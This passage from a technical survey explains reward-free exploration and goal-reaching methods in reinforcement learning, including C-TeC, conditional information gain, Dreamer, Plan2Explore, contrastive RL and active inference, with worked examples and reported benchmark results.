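With perfect networks, the average reward would equal

H(S_f | s, a) + E[log p(s_f)],

leaving out constants, where p(s_f) is how often s_f occurs as a later state in the records. Mohamed and colleagues call the entropy H "surprise" and the other term "familiarity". The agent prefers actions that could lead to many different futures, provided it has seen those futures before.

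Suppose the robot's records cover four rooms equally. An action that always takes it to the bathroom scores 0 − 2 = −2 bits. An action that could take it to any of the four rooms scores 2 − 2 = 0, the maximum. If another room made up only 1% of the records, an action that always led there would score −6.6 bits. C-TeC therefore doesn't send the robot straight to unfamiliar places. The robot discovers new states on the way to varied ones and adds them to its records, which gradually extends the range of futures it seeks.

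The television does not change this sum, because its 256 images add 8 bits of surprise but each image is so rare that familiarity falls by 8 bits. Mohamed and colleagues found that the noise had no effect on performance in their noisy-television grid. They also report the best coverage of states so far in mazes for simulated ants and humanoids, in robot-arm tasks and in Craftax-Classic, a game of gathering and crafting.

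The formula doesn't fully explain these results. C-TeC worked much less reliably when a single network evaluated state, action and future together, although the same theory applies. Real networks also make errors, which add to the reward wherever the agent's representations are poor. Part of C-TeC's success may come from rewarding the agent for these errors, as ordinary curiosity methods do.

### Counting each discovery once

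When an agent plans several steps ahead, ensemble disagreement can also reward it more than once for the same uncertainty. For example, the robot may consider a plan to push the same stuck door 15 times. Its models' predictions differ for every push, so the plan earns 15 rewards, although one push might be enough to learn what happens.

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, start from the information that a whole imagined trajectory would provide about the model's parameters w, given the past data D:

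I(w; s₁, …, s_T | D) = Σ I(w; s_t | s₁, …, s_{t−1}, D).

Each term on the right counts only what step t adds to the earlier steps. These terms are too hard to compute for deep networks, so the method, conditional information gain, estimates them from the ensemble. Let δ_k(t) be the difference between model k's prediction at step t and the average prediction, and let K_jt be the average of δ_k(j)·δ_k(t) over the models. The reward for step t is

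r_t = log( K_tt + n − k_tᵀ(K_{<t} + nI)⁻¹k_t ),

where K_tt is the ordinary disagreement, n is the estimated noise, k_t contains the values K_jt for earlier steps j, and K_{<t} is the table of values among those steps. The subtracted part is the disagreement that step t shares with what came before.

If the models' disagreement is 1 and the noise is 0.1, the robot's first push at the door earns log 1.1 = 0.10. A second push earns log(1.1 − 1/1.1) = −1.66 if the models disagree about it in exactly the same way. Pulling a curtain instead earns 0.10 again if the models' disagreements about the curtain are unrelated to their disagreements about the door.

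Joseph and colleagues compared this reward with six others on 12 tasks, giving every agent the same kind of world model. In one clean maze of many rooms, their agent completed about ten times as many episodes as one rewarded for plain disagreement. It had no advantage on tasks that were easy to explore. In another clean maze, an entropy reward based on nearest neighbours did about twice as well as theirs.

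That lead disappeared when the researchers added random observations that depended on the agent's actions. ICM, RND and the entropy reward almost never succeeded on any of the three noisy grid tasks. Only conditional information gain and plain disagreement still worked, and conditional information gain did better on all three. In a noisy maze for a simulated ant, conditional information gain kept nearly all of its coverage, while plain disagreement lost some.

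These tests suggest that removing repetition helps an agent find its way through a large space, although Keller and colleagues found that simpler curiosity rewards often do as well for building world models. The evidence is limited to imagined plans of about 15 steps, and the amount of computation grows with the cube of the plan's length. On a noisy button puzzle, an agent using the product of two older rewards explored more than one using conditional information gain, and Joseph and colleagues could not explain why.

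## Simulation experiments on world models built without reward

An agent can explore a large area and still learn little that helps with a later task. To find out what it has learned, researchers can keep its world model, use that model to train a policy for a task, and test the policy. Most of these experiments build on Dreamer, an algorithm that Danijar Hafner and colleagues first published in 2019. Dreamer normally learns from extrinsic reward, but it can learn almost all of its world model without it.

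### How Dreamer learns a world model

Zhu distinguishes world models that predict observations, such as the next camera image, from those that predict a latent state, a compact code that the model learns for itself. Dreamer predicts latent states. Each has two parts: a memory h, which summarises what has happened so far, and a code z, which describes the present moment. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3, which does the following at each time step t:

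1. It updates the memory from the previous latent state and action: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).
2. Before it receives the new image, it predicts z_t from the memory alone. This prediction is a probability distribution, the prior p(z_t | h_t).
3. An encoder network processes the new image x_t. The model combines the result with the memory to form another distribution, the posterior q(z_t | h_t, x_t), and draws z_t from it.
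4. A decoder network reconstructs the image from h_t and z_t.

Suppose the robot in the flat has just pressed the light switch for the first time. The prior probability that the lamp is on is 50%. The new image is bright, so the posterior probability is 99%. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between these distributions is 0.92 bits, which measures what the model failed to predict. After enough presses, the prior probability is also 99%, and the divergence falls to zero.

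Leaving out rewards and episode endings, the training loss for each step is

−log p(x_t | h_t, z_t) + max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p]) + 0.1 · max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)]),

where sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats a distribution as fixed. The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The next trains the prior to match the posterior, so that the model predicts better. The last trains the encoder to choose codes that are easier to predict. An encoder that gave every image the same code would be perfectly predictable and useless, but it would make reconstruction impossible. The two KL terms also stop having any effect once the divergence, added up over the whole code, is below 1 nat (1.44 bits).

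The television makes these terms conflict. If z records which of the 256 images is on the screen, the divergence stays at 8 bits per frame, no matter how long the model trains. The divergence term therefore pushes the encoder to leave the image out of z, while the reconstruction term pushes it to include the image, especially if the screen fills much of the view.

DreamerV3 also learns to predict rewards and whether the episode will continue. To find out which signals matter, Hafner and colleagues trained agents on 14 tasks, preventing the reward and value predictions from influencing the latent states in some agents and preventing the reconstruction of sensory inputs from doing so in others. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. So even when DreamerV3 has a reward, it learns most of what it needs to represent from the sensory consequences of its actions.

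### Training a policy on imagined trajectories

Dreamer trains its policy inside the model. It starts from a latent state in its stored experience, and the policy chooses an action. The model updates its memory and draws the next z from the prior, since there is no image to look at. Keller and colleagues repeat this for 15 steps. A network called the critic estimates how much reward would follow after that. Working backwards from the last step, the agent calculates the return

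R_t = r_{t+1} + d_{t+1} · [(1 − λ) · v(s_{t+1}) + λ · R_{t+1}],

where r is the predicted reward, v the critic's estimate, s the latent state (h and z together), and d the predicted chance that the episode continues, multiplied by the discount factor. The constant λ is 0.95, so the return relies mostly on imagined rewards and a little on the critic at each step. Training then makes actions more likely if their return exceeds the critic's estimate.

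The robot could practise thousands of trips to the kitchen this way without moving. In the real flat it follows the trained policy and doesn't plan ahead. The robot can use the same model to train a policy for any reward it can calculate from latent states, including an intrinsic one. But if it has never been in the bathroom, its imagined trips there are guesses.

### Plan2Explore: seeking what the model doesn't know

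Plan2Explore, which *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* introduced in 2020, uses imagined trajectories to decide where to explore. The agent repeats a cycle:

1. Train the world model on all the experience so far.
2. Train five small networks to predict the encoding of the next image from the latent state and action.
3. Train an exploration policy in imagination, with the disagreement between these predictions as its reward.
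4. Run this policy in the environment and add the results to the stored experience.

Rybkin, Hafner and Pathak (2020), in *Plan2Explore*, explain that agents without a world model reinforce behaviour that led to something new in the past, even if it is no longer new. If such a robot got a large reward for entering the kitchen yesterday, it might go back there today. A robot using Plan2Explore can simulate the trip first, find that its five networks now make similar predictions about the kitchen, and try the bathroom instead.

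Once given a task, the agent uses the reward function to score its stored experience, learns to predict these scores from latent states, and trains a new policy in imagination. The experiments used simulated bodies with camera images as input, and the highest possible score was 1,000. In the zero-shot test, agents explored for 3.5 million steps. In the few-shot test, they explored for 1 million steps and then practised the task for 150,000. For comparison, Dreamer trained for the same total number of steps with task rewards throughout.

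| Agent | Zero-shot, average of 20 tasks | Few-shot, average of 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, with task reward | 695 | 700 |
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 644 |
| Prediction error as reward | 489 | 538 |
| Random actions | 342 | 155 |

A version that looked only one step beyond its stored experience scored 259 in the few-shot test, so planning further ahead made a large difference. Scores varied widely between tasks. In the zero-shot test, Plan2Explore beat Dreamer at making a one-legged body hop (433 to 337), but scored 183 to Dreamer's 921 at making a four-legged body walk. Random actions did better than Plan2Explore on four of the 20 tasks.

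Exploring without a task also produced a more general model. When the researchers trained Dreamer to make the half-cheetah run forwards and then reused its experience for running backwards and for flipping in both directions, it did about as badly on the new tasks as an agent that had moved at random. Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks.

### Early benchmarks

Laskin and colleagues tested eight methods on their 2021 benchmark, URLB, and none of them used a world model to train its policy. The best reached 40–70% of the score of an agent fully trained on the task. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer pretraining either brought no improvement or made the results worse.

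Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, used Dreamer to raise the score with camera images to 93.6%. Plan2Explore reached 76.6%, and the best of the original methods reached 39.0%. Rajeswar and colleagues argue that without a world model, everything an agent learns in pretraining depends on its intrinsic reward. That reward changes when the agent is given a task, but the way its body moves stays the same. They therefore kept the world model and discarded the critic. They kept the exploration policy only for tasks with frequent rewards, because it made other tasks harder. They also point out that the environment hardly changes between pretraining and testing, which favours world models.

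Results were less encouraging in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*. Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, reports that Plan2Explore averaged 2.1 points after 1 million steps, the same as random actions. Dreamer's second version, which learned from the game's reward, averaged 9.0, and human experts averaged 14.3.

### Comparing 24 intrinsic rewards

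These studies used different algorithms and at most a few intrinsic rewards. In November 2026, Keller and colleagues compared 24 such rewards in a common DreamerV3 framework: nine curiosity rewards, four entropy rewards (which spread out the agent's visits), and eleven competency rewards (based on skills or empowerment). Each reward trained only the exploration policy, so it could improve the world model only by leading the agent to collect better experience.

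The researchers combined every reward with three ways of learning the latent state. DreamerV3 reconstructs images. The method from *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) predicts the encoding of the next image from past latent states and actions. The method from *R2-Dreamer* (2026) matches the current latent state to the encoding of the current image.

Without a decoder, a model could make its predictions match by giving every image the same code. To prevent this, both decoder-free methods use the loss

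Σ (1 − C_ii)² + 0.0005 · Σ C_ij²,

where C_ij is the correlation between feature i of the prediction and feature j of the target, and the second sum covers pairs with i ≠ j. The first sum requires corresponding features to vary together, which a constant code can't do. The second discourages different features from carrying the same information.

These were the main experiments:

| Environment | Input | Steps before practice | Steps of task practice |
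|---|---|---|---|
| 25 control tasks (DreamerV3 only) | Body sensors | 1 million | None |
| Two-legged walker | Body sensors or images | 1 million | None, or 200,000 for running |
| Craftax-Classic | Images | 5 million | None, or 500,000 |

Craftax-Classic, introduced in *Craftax* (2024), is a faster version of Crafter with a few small changes. Each game takes place in a new world, of which the player sees only the nearby part. The player gets 1 point the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements in a game, plus 0.1 for each point of health it gains and minus 0.1 for each point it loses. Many achievements depend on others. For example, to collect a diamond, the player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, which the player needs a wooden pickaxe to collect.

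### Strong control of bodies, weaker results in Craftax

Using input from body sensors, many of the agents matched Dreamer agents trained on the task reward, without practicing for the tasks. In Craftax, the best agent reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score. Agents trained with a plain prediction-error reward did particularly well there, while many of those trained with entropy or competency rewards did no better than random actions.

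Images alone don't explain the gap, because in the walker experiment the best agents came close to task-trained ones with images too. The agents collected experience in the standing task's environment, and the researchers then trained policies for walking and running inside the agents' world models. Craftax is harder because the agent has to work through a long series of steps and remember what it has found. An agent that never makes a wooden pickaxe also can't find out what the pickaxe does to stone, whereas the walker's body obeys the same physics in every task.

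A test with a simulated robot arm in a kitchen also gave mixed results. After 1 million steps, an agent using RND opened the microwave every time. But only one of the 24 rewards led the arm to turn on a burner, with a 20% success rate, and none led it to open a hinged cabinet.

The competency rewards did much worse than the other rewards when the agents learned from images. Keller and colleagues suspect this is because most competency rewards estimate mutual information, which is difficult with so many features. In their version of DIAYN, for example, the classifier can use many easy cues in an image to tell the 50 skill codes apart, such as the direction the player faces. Once it identifies the codes with certainty, the reward reaches its maximum of log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, so making a tool wouldn't increase the agent's reward.

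In Craftax, competency rewards did better with the two decoder-free models than with reconstruction, so the representation probably contributes to the problem. But Rajeswar and colleagues found skills relatively effective for a robot arm, so skills can work with images. The comparison also puts skills at a disadvantage, because the world model never receives the skill code and the task policy can't use the skills. A skill therefore helps only through the experience it collects. Keller and colleagues leave planning with the learned skills to future work.

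### Never Give Up in Craftax

For the few-shot tests, the researchers kept the world model and stored experience but replaced the reward predictor, policy and critic with untrained ones. The agent trained these for 5,000 updates inside the fixed model, then practised in the environment while the model continued to learn. The best agent in Craftax used reconstruction and a reward called Never Give Up. After 500,000 steps of practice it scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch, which needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8.

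Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, designed this reward to combine novelty within an episode with novelty over the agent's lifetime:

r = (1 / √n) · min(max(α, 1), 5).

Here n is an estimate of how many similar states the agent has already visited in the current episode. The agent compares states using features from an inverse model, which tend to leave out what it can't influence. The factor α is 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the RND error exceeds its average. If the robot has already had four similar views of the kitchen in this episode, 1/√n is 0.5. If the RND error there is two standard deviations above average, α is 3 and the reward is 1.5. Once the kitchen is familiar, α falls to 1 or less, but the reward drops only to 0.5, and it recovers at the start of the next episode.

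Such a reward suits a game in which the player starts each episode with nothing. An agent that stops seeking wood once it is familiar, as RND agents did with keys in *Montezuma's Revenge*, will never reach iron.

Keller and colleagues also think that the two kinds of memory explain the result in Craftax. However, their version computes n only from states in the same trajectory, and the imagined trajectories that train the policy last 15 steps, so the reward can't depend on what the agent did much earlier in the game. Adding the episodic part to RND also made only a small difference on average. The table shows how much pretraining raised the score after practice, as a percentage of the task-trained agent's score. Values are averaged over nine settings (the walker with body sensors, the walker with images, and Craftax, each with all three world models).

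| Simpler reward | Gain | Related, more elaborate rewards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in the latent state | 17.7 | ICM | 12.8 |
| | | C-TeC | 0.8 |
| Disagreement, as in Plan2Explore | 19.8 | MAX (disagreement between predicted distributions) | 18.0 |
| | | Conditional information gain | 10.7 |
| RND | 20.1 | Never Give Up | 23.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour entropy (modified APT) | −1.7 | Proto-RL (entropy with features learned by grouping states) | 25.8 |

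C-TeC and conditional information gain were among the best explorers in the previous section, but they came last in their groups here. This could mean that wide coverage isn't what makes a model useful, or that the methods worked less well after Keller and colleagues adapted them to Dreamer. For instance, they trained the features of the APT-style reward differently from the original method, so that reward's poor result may not reflect how well APT itself works.

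The pretrained agent needed 500,000 steps on the task and the agent trained from scratch needed 3.1 million, but this comparison leaves out the 5 million steps of pretraining. With those included, the pretrained agent needed 5.5 million steps, more than training from scratch. If pretraining helped equally with other tasks, it would save steps overall from the second task on, since two tasks would take 6 million steps with pretraining and 6.2 million without. Keller and colleagues tested only one reward function in Craftax, so they don't know whether pretraining would help equally with other tasks.

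*Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025) describes a stronger alternative to training from scratch with DreamerV3. Its agent learned from the game's reward with a different world model and was the first to earn more reward than human experts in Craftax-Classic.

### Why more imagined practice did harm

Practicing a task in imagination uses no environment steps, but too much of it before real practice can make the agent perform worse after that practice. Keller and colleagues compared 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 updates of the task policy in imagination, using seven of the best intrinsic rewards. For the walker with images, more updates improved performance both zero-shot and after real practice. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved zero-shot performance but worsened performance after real practice. Going to 500,000 updates brought no further zero-shot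 improvement and made performance after real practice much worse.

Their explanation is that the model may predict familiar situations well but predict poorly in the ones the agent needs for further progress. Suppose the agent has often collected wood during exploration but has hardly ever made an iron tool. In imagination, gathering wood reliably earns points, while the model's predictions about making iron tools are unreliable. Long training makes the policy very likely to choose wood, whereas a policy with less training still tries other things. When real practice starts, the agent with long training keeps gathering wood and so collects little of the experience that would correct its model.

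The walker avoids this problem if its exploration has already covered most of the movements it needs. But the policies given 500,000 updates had trained throughout pretraining, while the world model was still changing, whereas the others started from scratch in a finished model. Part of the harm may therefore come from behavior the policies learned in an early, inaccurate model. The drop between 5,000 and 50,000 updates is better evidence that imagined practice itself can do harm.

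### Where task information enters the experiments

The zero-shot agents did no task-directed practice, but during pretraining they did receive task rewards, which trained a separate reward predictor and task policy. Keller and colleagues kept these rewards from influencing the world model and the exploration policy, so the results are still evidence about experience that an agent collected without a task. But someone has to supply the rewards, which for a robot in a flat could mean scoring up to a million steps of driving, even though the scores wouldn't affect where the robot went.

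In the few-shot tests, the pretrained agents also started practice with up to 500,000 stored steps, and the new reward predictor could learn from the rewards recorded there. The agent that trained from scratch had no such records, so its lower score reflects the lack of both a pretrained world model and recorded rewards.

The world model also gets information from episode endings. It learns to predict them during pretraining, and this prediction influences its latent states. Early endings in Craftax usually mean the player has died. The agent expects no further intrinsic reward after that, so it has a reason to stay alive even before it is given a task. The image also shows the player's health, food and tools, and making an iron pickaxe takes a single action once the player has the materials, whereas a physical robot would have to learn a long series of movements.

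Finally, 24 rewards and three world models give 72 combinations, and the researchers chose the best one after seeing the test scores. The score of 15.8 is therefore probably somewhat optimistic, and someone with a new environment wouldn't know in advance which combination to use.

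## Simulation experiments on agents that pursue goals without reward

The agents in the previous section explored first and received a task afterwards. An agent can also have a goal from the start, without any reward. Either a person gives it a goal state, such as a picture of the ball beside the front door, or the agent forms preferences from what it usually senses.

In contrastive reinforcement learning, which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2022, the agent learns from whatever states it reaches. If it learned only from a reward for reaching the goal, it would learn nothing until it first succeeded.

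### Learning which states follow an action

Like the exploration method C-TeC, it uses two networks, which encode a state and action and a later state as lists of numbers, φ(s, a) and ψ(s_f). Their product, f(s, a, s_f) = φ(s, a)·ψ(s_f), is a score for how well the two match. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a state s and an action a from the agent's records.
2. Pick a state s₁ that followed in the same episode. Shorter delays are more likely, because the chance of a delay of t steps is proportional to γᵗ.
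3. Mix s₁ with other states s₂, …, s_N that followed randomly chosen actions.
4. Train the networks to recognise s₁ among them.
5. Train the policy to choose actions that have a high score for a given goal.

The loss in step 4 is

−log( exp f(s, a, s₁) / Σ exp f(s, a, s_j) ) + 0.01 · ( log Σ exp f(s, a, s_j) )²,

where both sums run over all N states. Adding the same amount to every score of one action would leave the first term unchanged but could make that action look better than the others. The second term discourages such shifts.

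Suppose the kitchen and the bedroom each make up 10% of the later states in the robot's records. When the robot has driven forward from the hall, the kitchen makes up 40% of the later states and the bedroom 5%, so the kitchen is 4 times as common as usual and the bedroom half as common. If the networks compare only these two states, the best probability to give the kitchen is 4 / (4 + 0.5), or 89%, which makes the first term of the loss 0.12. Networks that gave both states the same probability would have a loss of 0.69.

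After enough training, the score approaches the logarithm of this ratio:

f(s, a, s_f) = log p(s_f | s, a) − log p(s_f).

If turning left leads to the kitchen only 20% of the time, its ratio is 2, so a robot whose goal is the kitchen drives forward. But these percentages describe what the robot did after driving forward in the past, when its policy may have been much worse.

### A single difficult goal

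People usually give such agents a range of goals, from easy to hard. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave theirs only one hard goal per task. In three tasks, a simulated robot arm had to move a block to another bin, put a lid on a box or push a peg into a hole. In the fourth, a point had to get through a spiral maze. The agents always tried to reach the hard goal while collecting data, but the policy was also trained with other recorded states as goals.

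Random actions never solved any of the arm tasks in 600,000 episodes of each, or the maze in 400,000. The single-goal agents first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. They also succeeded more often than agents that practised on a range of goals chosen by people. A standard algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), rarely reached the goals even when given a detailed reward for progress.

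The arm first learned to move its hand, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up, all before it had ever placed the object correctly. Some of its behavior looked more like play, such as punching the lid to flip it over. Training runs also ended with different strategies. In one, the arm flicked the block into the other bin, and in another it lifted the block and dropped it gently.

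Liu and colleagues identified the stages by watching saved versions of the agents, so the boundaries between stages are informal. One reason for their order is that the arm can't push a block before its hand can reach it. It is harder to explain why the agent kept trying new things when its records contained no example of success.

### Why the agent explores

Liu and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the agents did well because their policies specialised in the single goal, since training the policy on that goal alone made it worse. The representations seemed to matter, because the method stopped working when they replaced the product φ·ψ with a single network that received the state, action and goal together.

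*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* offers an explanation. Suppose training has made φ(s, a) equal to the average of ψ over the states that follow. The score for a goal g is then

φ(s, a)·ψ(g) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ E[ψ(sₜ)·ψ(g)].

This is an ordinary discounted return, in which the reward for each state is its similarity to the goal, ψ(s)·ψ(g). The agent therefore seeks states that its networks represent as similar to the goal, even if those states are far from it.

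At the start of training, the networks represent almost all states alike, so every room looks similar to the goal. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 everywhere and the robot keeps visiting the hall. To tell apart the states it has seen there, the networks need to represent how those states differ, not what they share with the goal. If the representations are vectors of fixed length, making the differences larger makes the shared part smaller. The paper proves that under simplified conditions, the visited states' similarity to the goal falls to zero as long as the goal is not among them. The kitchen, still at 0.9, then looks more like the goal than the hall does, so the robot goes there next. Once the robot finds the goal, training raises the similarity of the states along the successful route, and the robot keeps using that route.

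The researchers tested this by altering the agent's representations. When they gave a patch of floor in a four-room maze the same representation as the goal, the agent was drawn to it and often detoured there even on successful trips. They also built a version for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle that used a list of numbers for each state and no neural networks. Frequently visited states became less similar to the goal before the first success and more similar afterwards. A version that stored a separate similarity for every pair of states needed about 100 times as much experience.

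This is good evidence that similarity to the goal guides the agent, but the proof covers a somewhat different algorithm from the one in the original experiments. It requires lists of fixed length, which Liu and colleagues didn't use. The version without neural networks was also given the true transitions.

Giving an agent an unreachable goal is not yet a reliable substitute for curiosity, because two tests gave different results. The simplified agent explored all four rooms of its maze when its goal was a random list of numbers. In Liu and colleagues' maze, an agent with an unreachable goal moved towards it and got stuck, leaving much of the maze unexplored.

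### Networks with up to 1,024 layers

Most reinforcement learning agents use networks with two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained much deeper ones with the contrastive method. They added shortcuts that let information skip layers and normalised the values within each layer, because networks this deep are otherwise hard to train. The scores below are the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal.

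| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, pushing (easy) | 308 | 762 | 2.5× |
| Arm, bin picking (hard) | 38 | 219 | 5.7× |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8× |
| Ant, U4 maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25× |
| Humanoid, no maze | 12.6 | 649 | 52× |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50× |

The largest gains come from tasks that the small networks hardly solved. In another humanoid maze, the score rose about a thousandfold, but only from 0.06 to 59.

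Performance often jumped when the networks reached a certain depth, and the agents' behaviour changed too. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, while with 16 it walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, the humanoid struggled to get around the wall with 64 layers, but learned to throw itself over the wall with 256. Performance in this maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, although the policy network had only 512 in that run.

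Deeper networks could improve the results by learning more from the same data or by collecting better data. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues let one agent act while a deep and a shallow network both learned from the data it collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the acting agent had a deep network, but both did badly when the acting agent had a shallow network. Depth therefore helps with learning, but only if the data cover enough of the environment. This may be why depth helped little when agents learned from a fixed dataset. In two of three such tests, performance fell sharply with 64 layers.

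Deep networks also helped a simulated ant combine short trips into longer ones. In a U-shaped maze, an ant trained only on goals up to 3 units away sometimes reached a goal 6 units away when its network had 64 layers.

In eight of the ten tasks, the deep contrastive agents did better than all the other methods tested, including SAC with a reward for being near the goal. In the two humanoid mazes, SAC learned from less experience and the deep agents caught up later. Adding layers also lengthened training, from 3.2 hours with 4 layers to 134 hours with 1,024 in the U-shaped humanoid maze.

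### Teams with a shared goal

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to teams. The members of a team shared one policy network, but each chose its actions from its own observations. In battles based on the game *StarCraft II*, the goal was to reduce the enemies' total health to zero.

The comparison methods received a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. In one of five battles, the goal-reaching team won about three times as often as the better of the two main comparison methods. In the other four, it was the only one of the three to win. The team's members first fled to the edge of the map, where the enemy killed them, and later learned to stand still and shoot. By 2 million steps they had tried several strategies but had not yet won. They eventually learned to retreat between shots and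 to attack the same enemy together.

Nimonkar and colleagues also treated single robots as teams, with a separate agent controlling each limb. On two tasks, these teams learned faster than one policy that controlled the whole body. The researchers suggest that learning is easier when each agent has to consider only a few joints.

### How much supervision a goal provides

When states are countable, aiming for one goal state is mathematically the same as maximising a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. But a goal is usually easier to specify than a reward. Choosing one of the robot's 100 states takes 6.6 bits, while choosing a reward of 0 or 1 for every state takes 100 bits. Nobody has to score the robot's experience, so the robot counts as an unsupervised agent by the definition in the first section. However, it is given its task from the start, so its success is only weak evidence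 that such agents can prepare for unknown tasks.

A goal image can also contain too much information. A photograph of the ball beside the door may include the television, and the robot could then match it exactly only when the screen showed the same picture. A person can avoid this problem by deciding that only the ball's position counts. Wang and colleagues' benchmark does this for some goals, for example by using only part of the state.

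The way the goal is described can help the agent a great deal. In the *StarCraft* battles, the goal-reaching team's goals were expressed as amounts of enemy health, so it learned which actions lower enemy health long before it won. The methods with a reward for winning received no such hint. Nimonkar and colleagues report that their method also works without such a carefully chosen description, though the choice affects how it learns.

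An agent can also choose its own goals and learn which details matter. In *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018) stored an agent's past images and gave it one as a goal in each episode. They trained a network to pick out the goal from several decoy images, given only the agent's final image after a fixed number of steps. The agent's reward was the similarity between the final image and the goal, measured in the network's features. If the robot can't control the television, the picture on its screen at the end provides no clue to the goal, so training encourages the network to ignore it and use details the robot can control, such as the position of the ball if the robot can push it. The agents learned to reach many visual goals in Atari games and 3D mazes, and with simulated bodies.

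Such an agent doesn't need a person to choose its goals, which are images it has seen before, but it has no lasting preference among them.

### Surprise and expected free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed active inference, a theory that explains perception and action in living things. In this theory, an agent has lasting preferences in the form of expectations. It acts to avoid surprise, which is −log p(o), where p(o) is the probability its model assigns to an observation o. A curious agent that seeks prediction error instead increases a very similar quantity.

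Surprise is hard to calculate exactly when an observation could have many hidden causes. The agent therefore minimises an upper limit on it, the variational free energy:

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E[log p(o | s)] ≥ −log p(o).

Here q(s) is the agent's belief about the hidden state after the observation, and p(s) is its belief beforehand. Dreamer's training loss has the same two parts, one for how much the belief changed and one for how well the updated belief explains the image.

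Minimising F improves the agent's beliefs. To choose actions, the agent also needs to evaluate observations it hasn't made yet, and for this it uses the expected free energy:

G = −E[log p̃(o)] − E[KL(q(s | o) ‖ q(s))],

where p̃(o) is a distribution of preferred observations. Some versions add a bonus for varied actions. The first term is low if the agent expects to observe what it prefers. The second lowers G if the agent expects to learn something about the hidden state.

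Suppose the robot is in a dark room, and the ball is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The robot's preferred distribution gives 10% to darkness and 45% to each of the two lit views. If it stays in the dark, G is −log₂ 0.1 = 3.3 bits. If it turns on the lamp, the first term is −log₂ 0.45 = 1.15 bits, and learning where the ball is subtracts 1 bit, so G is 0.15 bits. The robot turns on the lamp because that gives the lower G. If the preferred distribution gave 90% to darkness and 5% to each lit view, the two values would swap and the robot would stay in the dark.

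*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) defines a preference as something the agent believes it is likely to work towards. The agent therefore doesn't need a reward, but it does need a preference distribution, p̃. A designer who writes p̃ by hand specifies the task almost as directly as with a reward. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021), the agent learns its preferences from experts, which is another form of supervision. *Active inference* (2019) notes that agents can also learn preferences over outcomes for themselves.

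### The dark-room problem

If agents want to avoid surprise, it seems they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version of this objection by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must have a purpose beyond reducing surprise.

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the standard reply, which is that surprise depends on the agent's model. Evolution and experience have given people a model in which they eat, drink and move around. Under that model, spending days in a dark room would be very surprising, even though each moment there is easy to predict. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might well expect to be in the dark.

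Another reply is that agents leave the dark room because they are optimistic about finding information and useful things outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) rejects this, because an agent that enters a dark room also does so expecting to end up where it belongs. Optimism in this sense doesn't explain why an agent should prefer one place to the other.

The standard reply shows that an agent can avoid surprise and still be active. But it implies that the agent's expectations determine almost everything it does, as the lamp example illustrates. Expectations fixed by evolution or a designer play the same role as the fixed costs in LeCun's proposal. If the expectations come from experience instead, a robot that has always been in the dark may well prefer to stay there.

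The bonus for information helps only while there is something to learn. A robot that already knows where the ball is gains no information by turning on the lamp, so only its preferences determine what it does. Preferences can also be designed to encourage exploration. In *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, the preferred distribution is the agent's own world model averaged over its possible actions. The expected free energy then reduces to information gain, which the agent uses to explore before it gets a task, but it has no preferred state to return to.

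### Reaching for a sticker

In *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025) let an agent learn its preferred observations by recording how often it has had each one. They call the resulting distribution the self-prior. Their simulated agent can touch its left arm with its right hand, and they tested how it responds to a sticker on that arm.

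In the simpler experiment, the hand had five positions, three of which were above touch sensors on the arm. A sticker constantly activated the sensor under it. The agent first moved at random for 10,000 steps without a sticker, so it got used to feeling a touch only where its hand was. When a sticker appeared on the arm, the agent moved its hand to the sticker and kept it there.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each of the 40 possible combinations of hand position and touch starts with a count of 1. The five familiar combinations each end up with a probability of about 20%, or 2.3 bits of surprise. A touch at position 1 while the hand is at position 4 has never occurred, so its probability is about 1 in 10,000, or 13.3 bits. If the agent stays at position 4 for four steps, its total surprise is 53 bits. If it moves to the sticker, the total is 31 bits, because it passes through two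 equally unfamiliar combinations but then feels a single touch under its hand, which is familiar.

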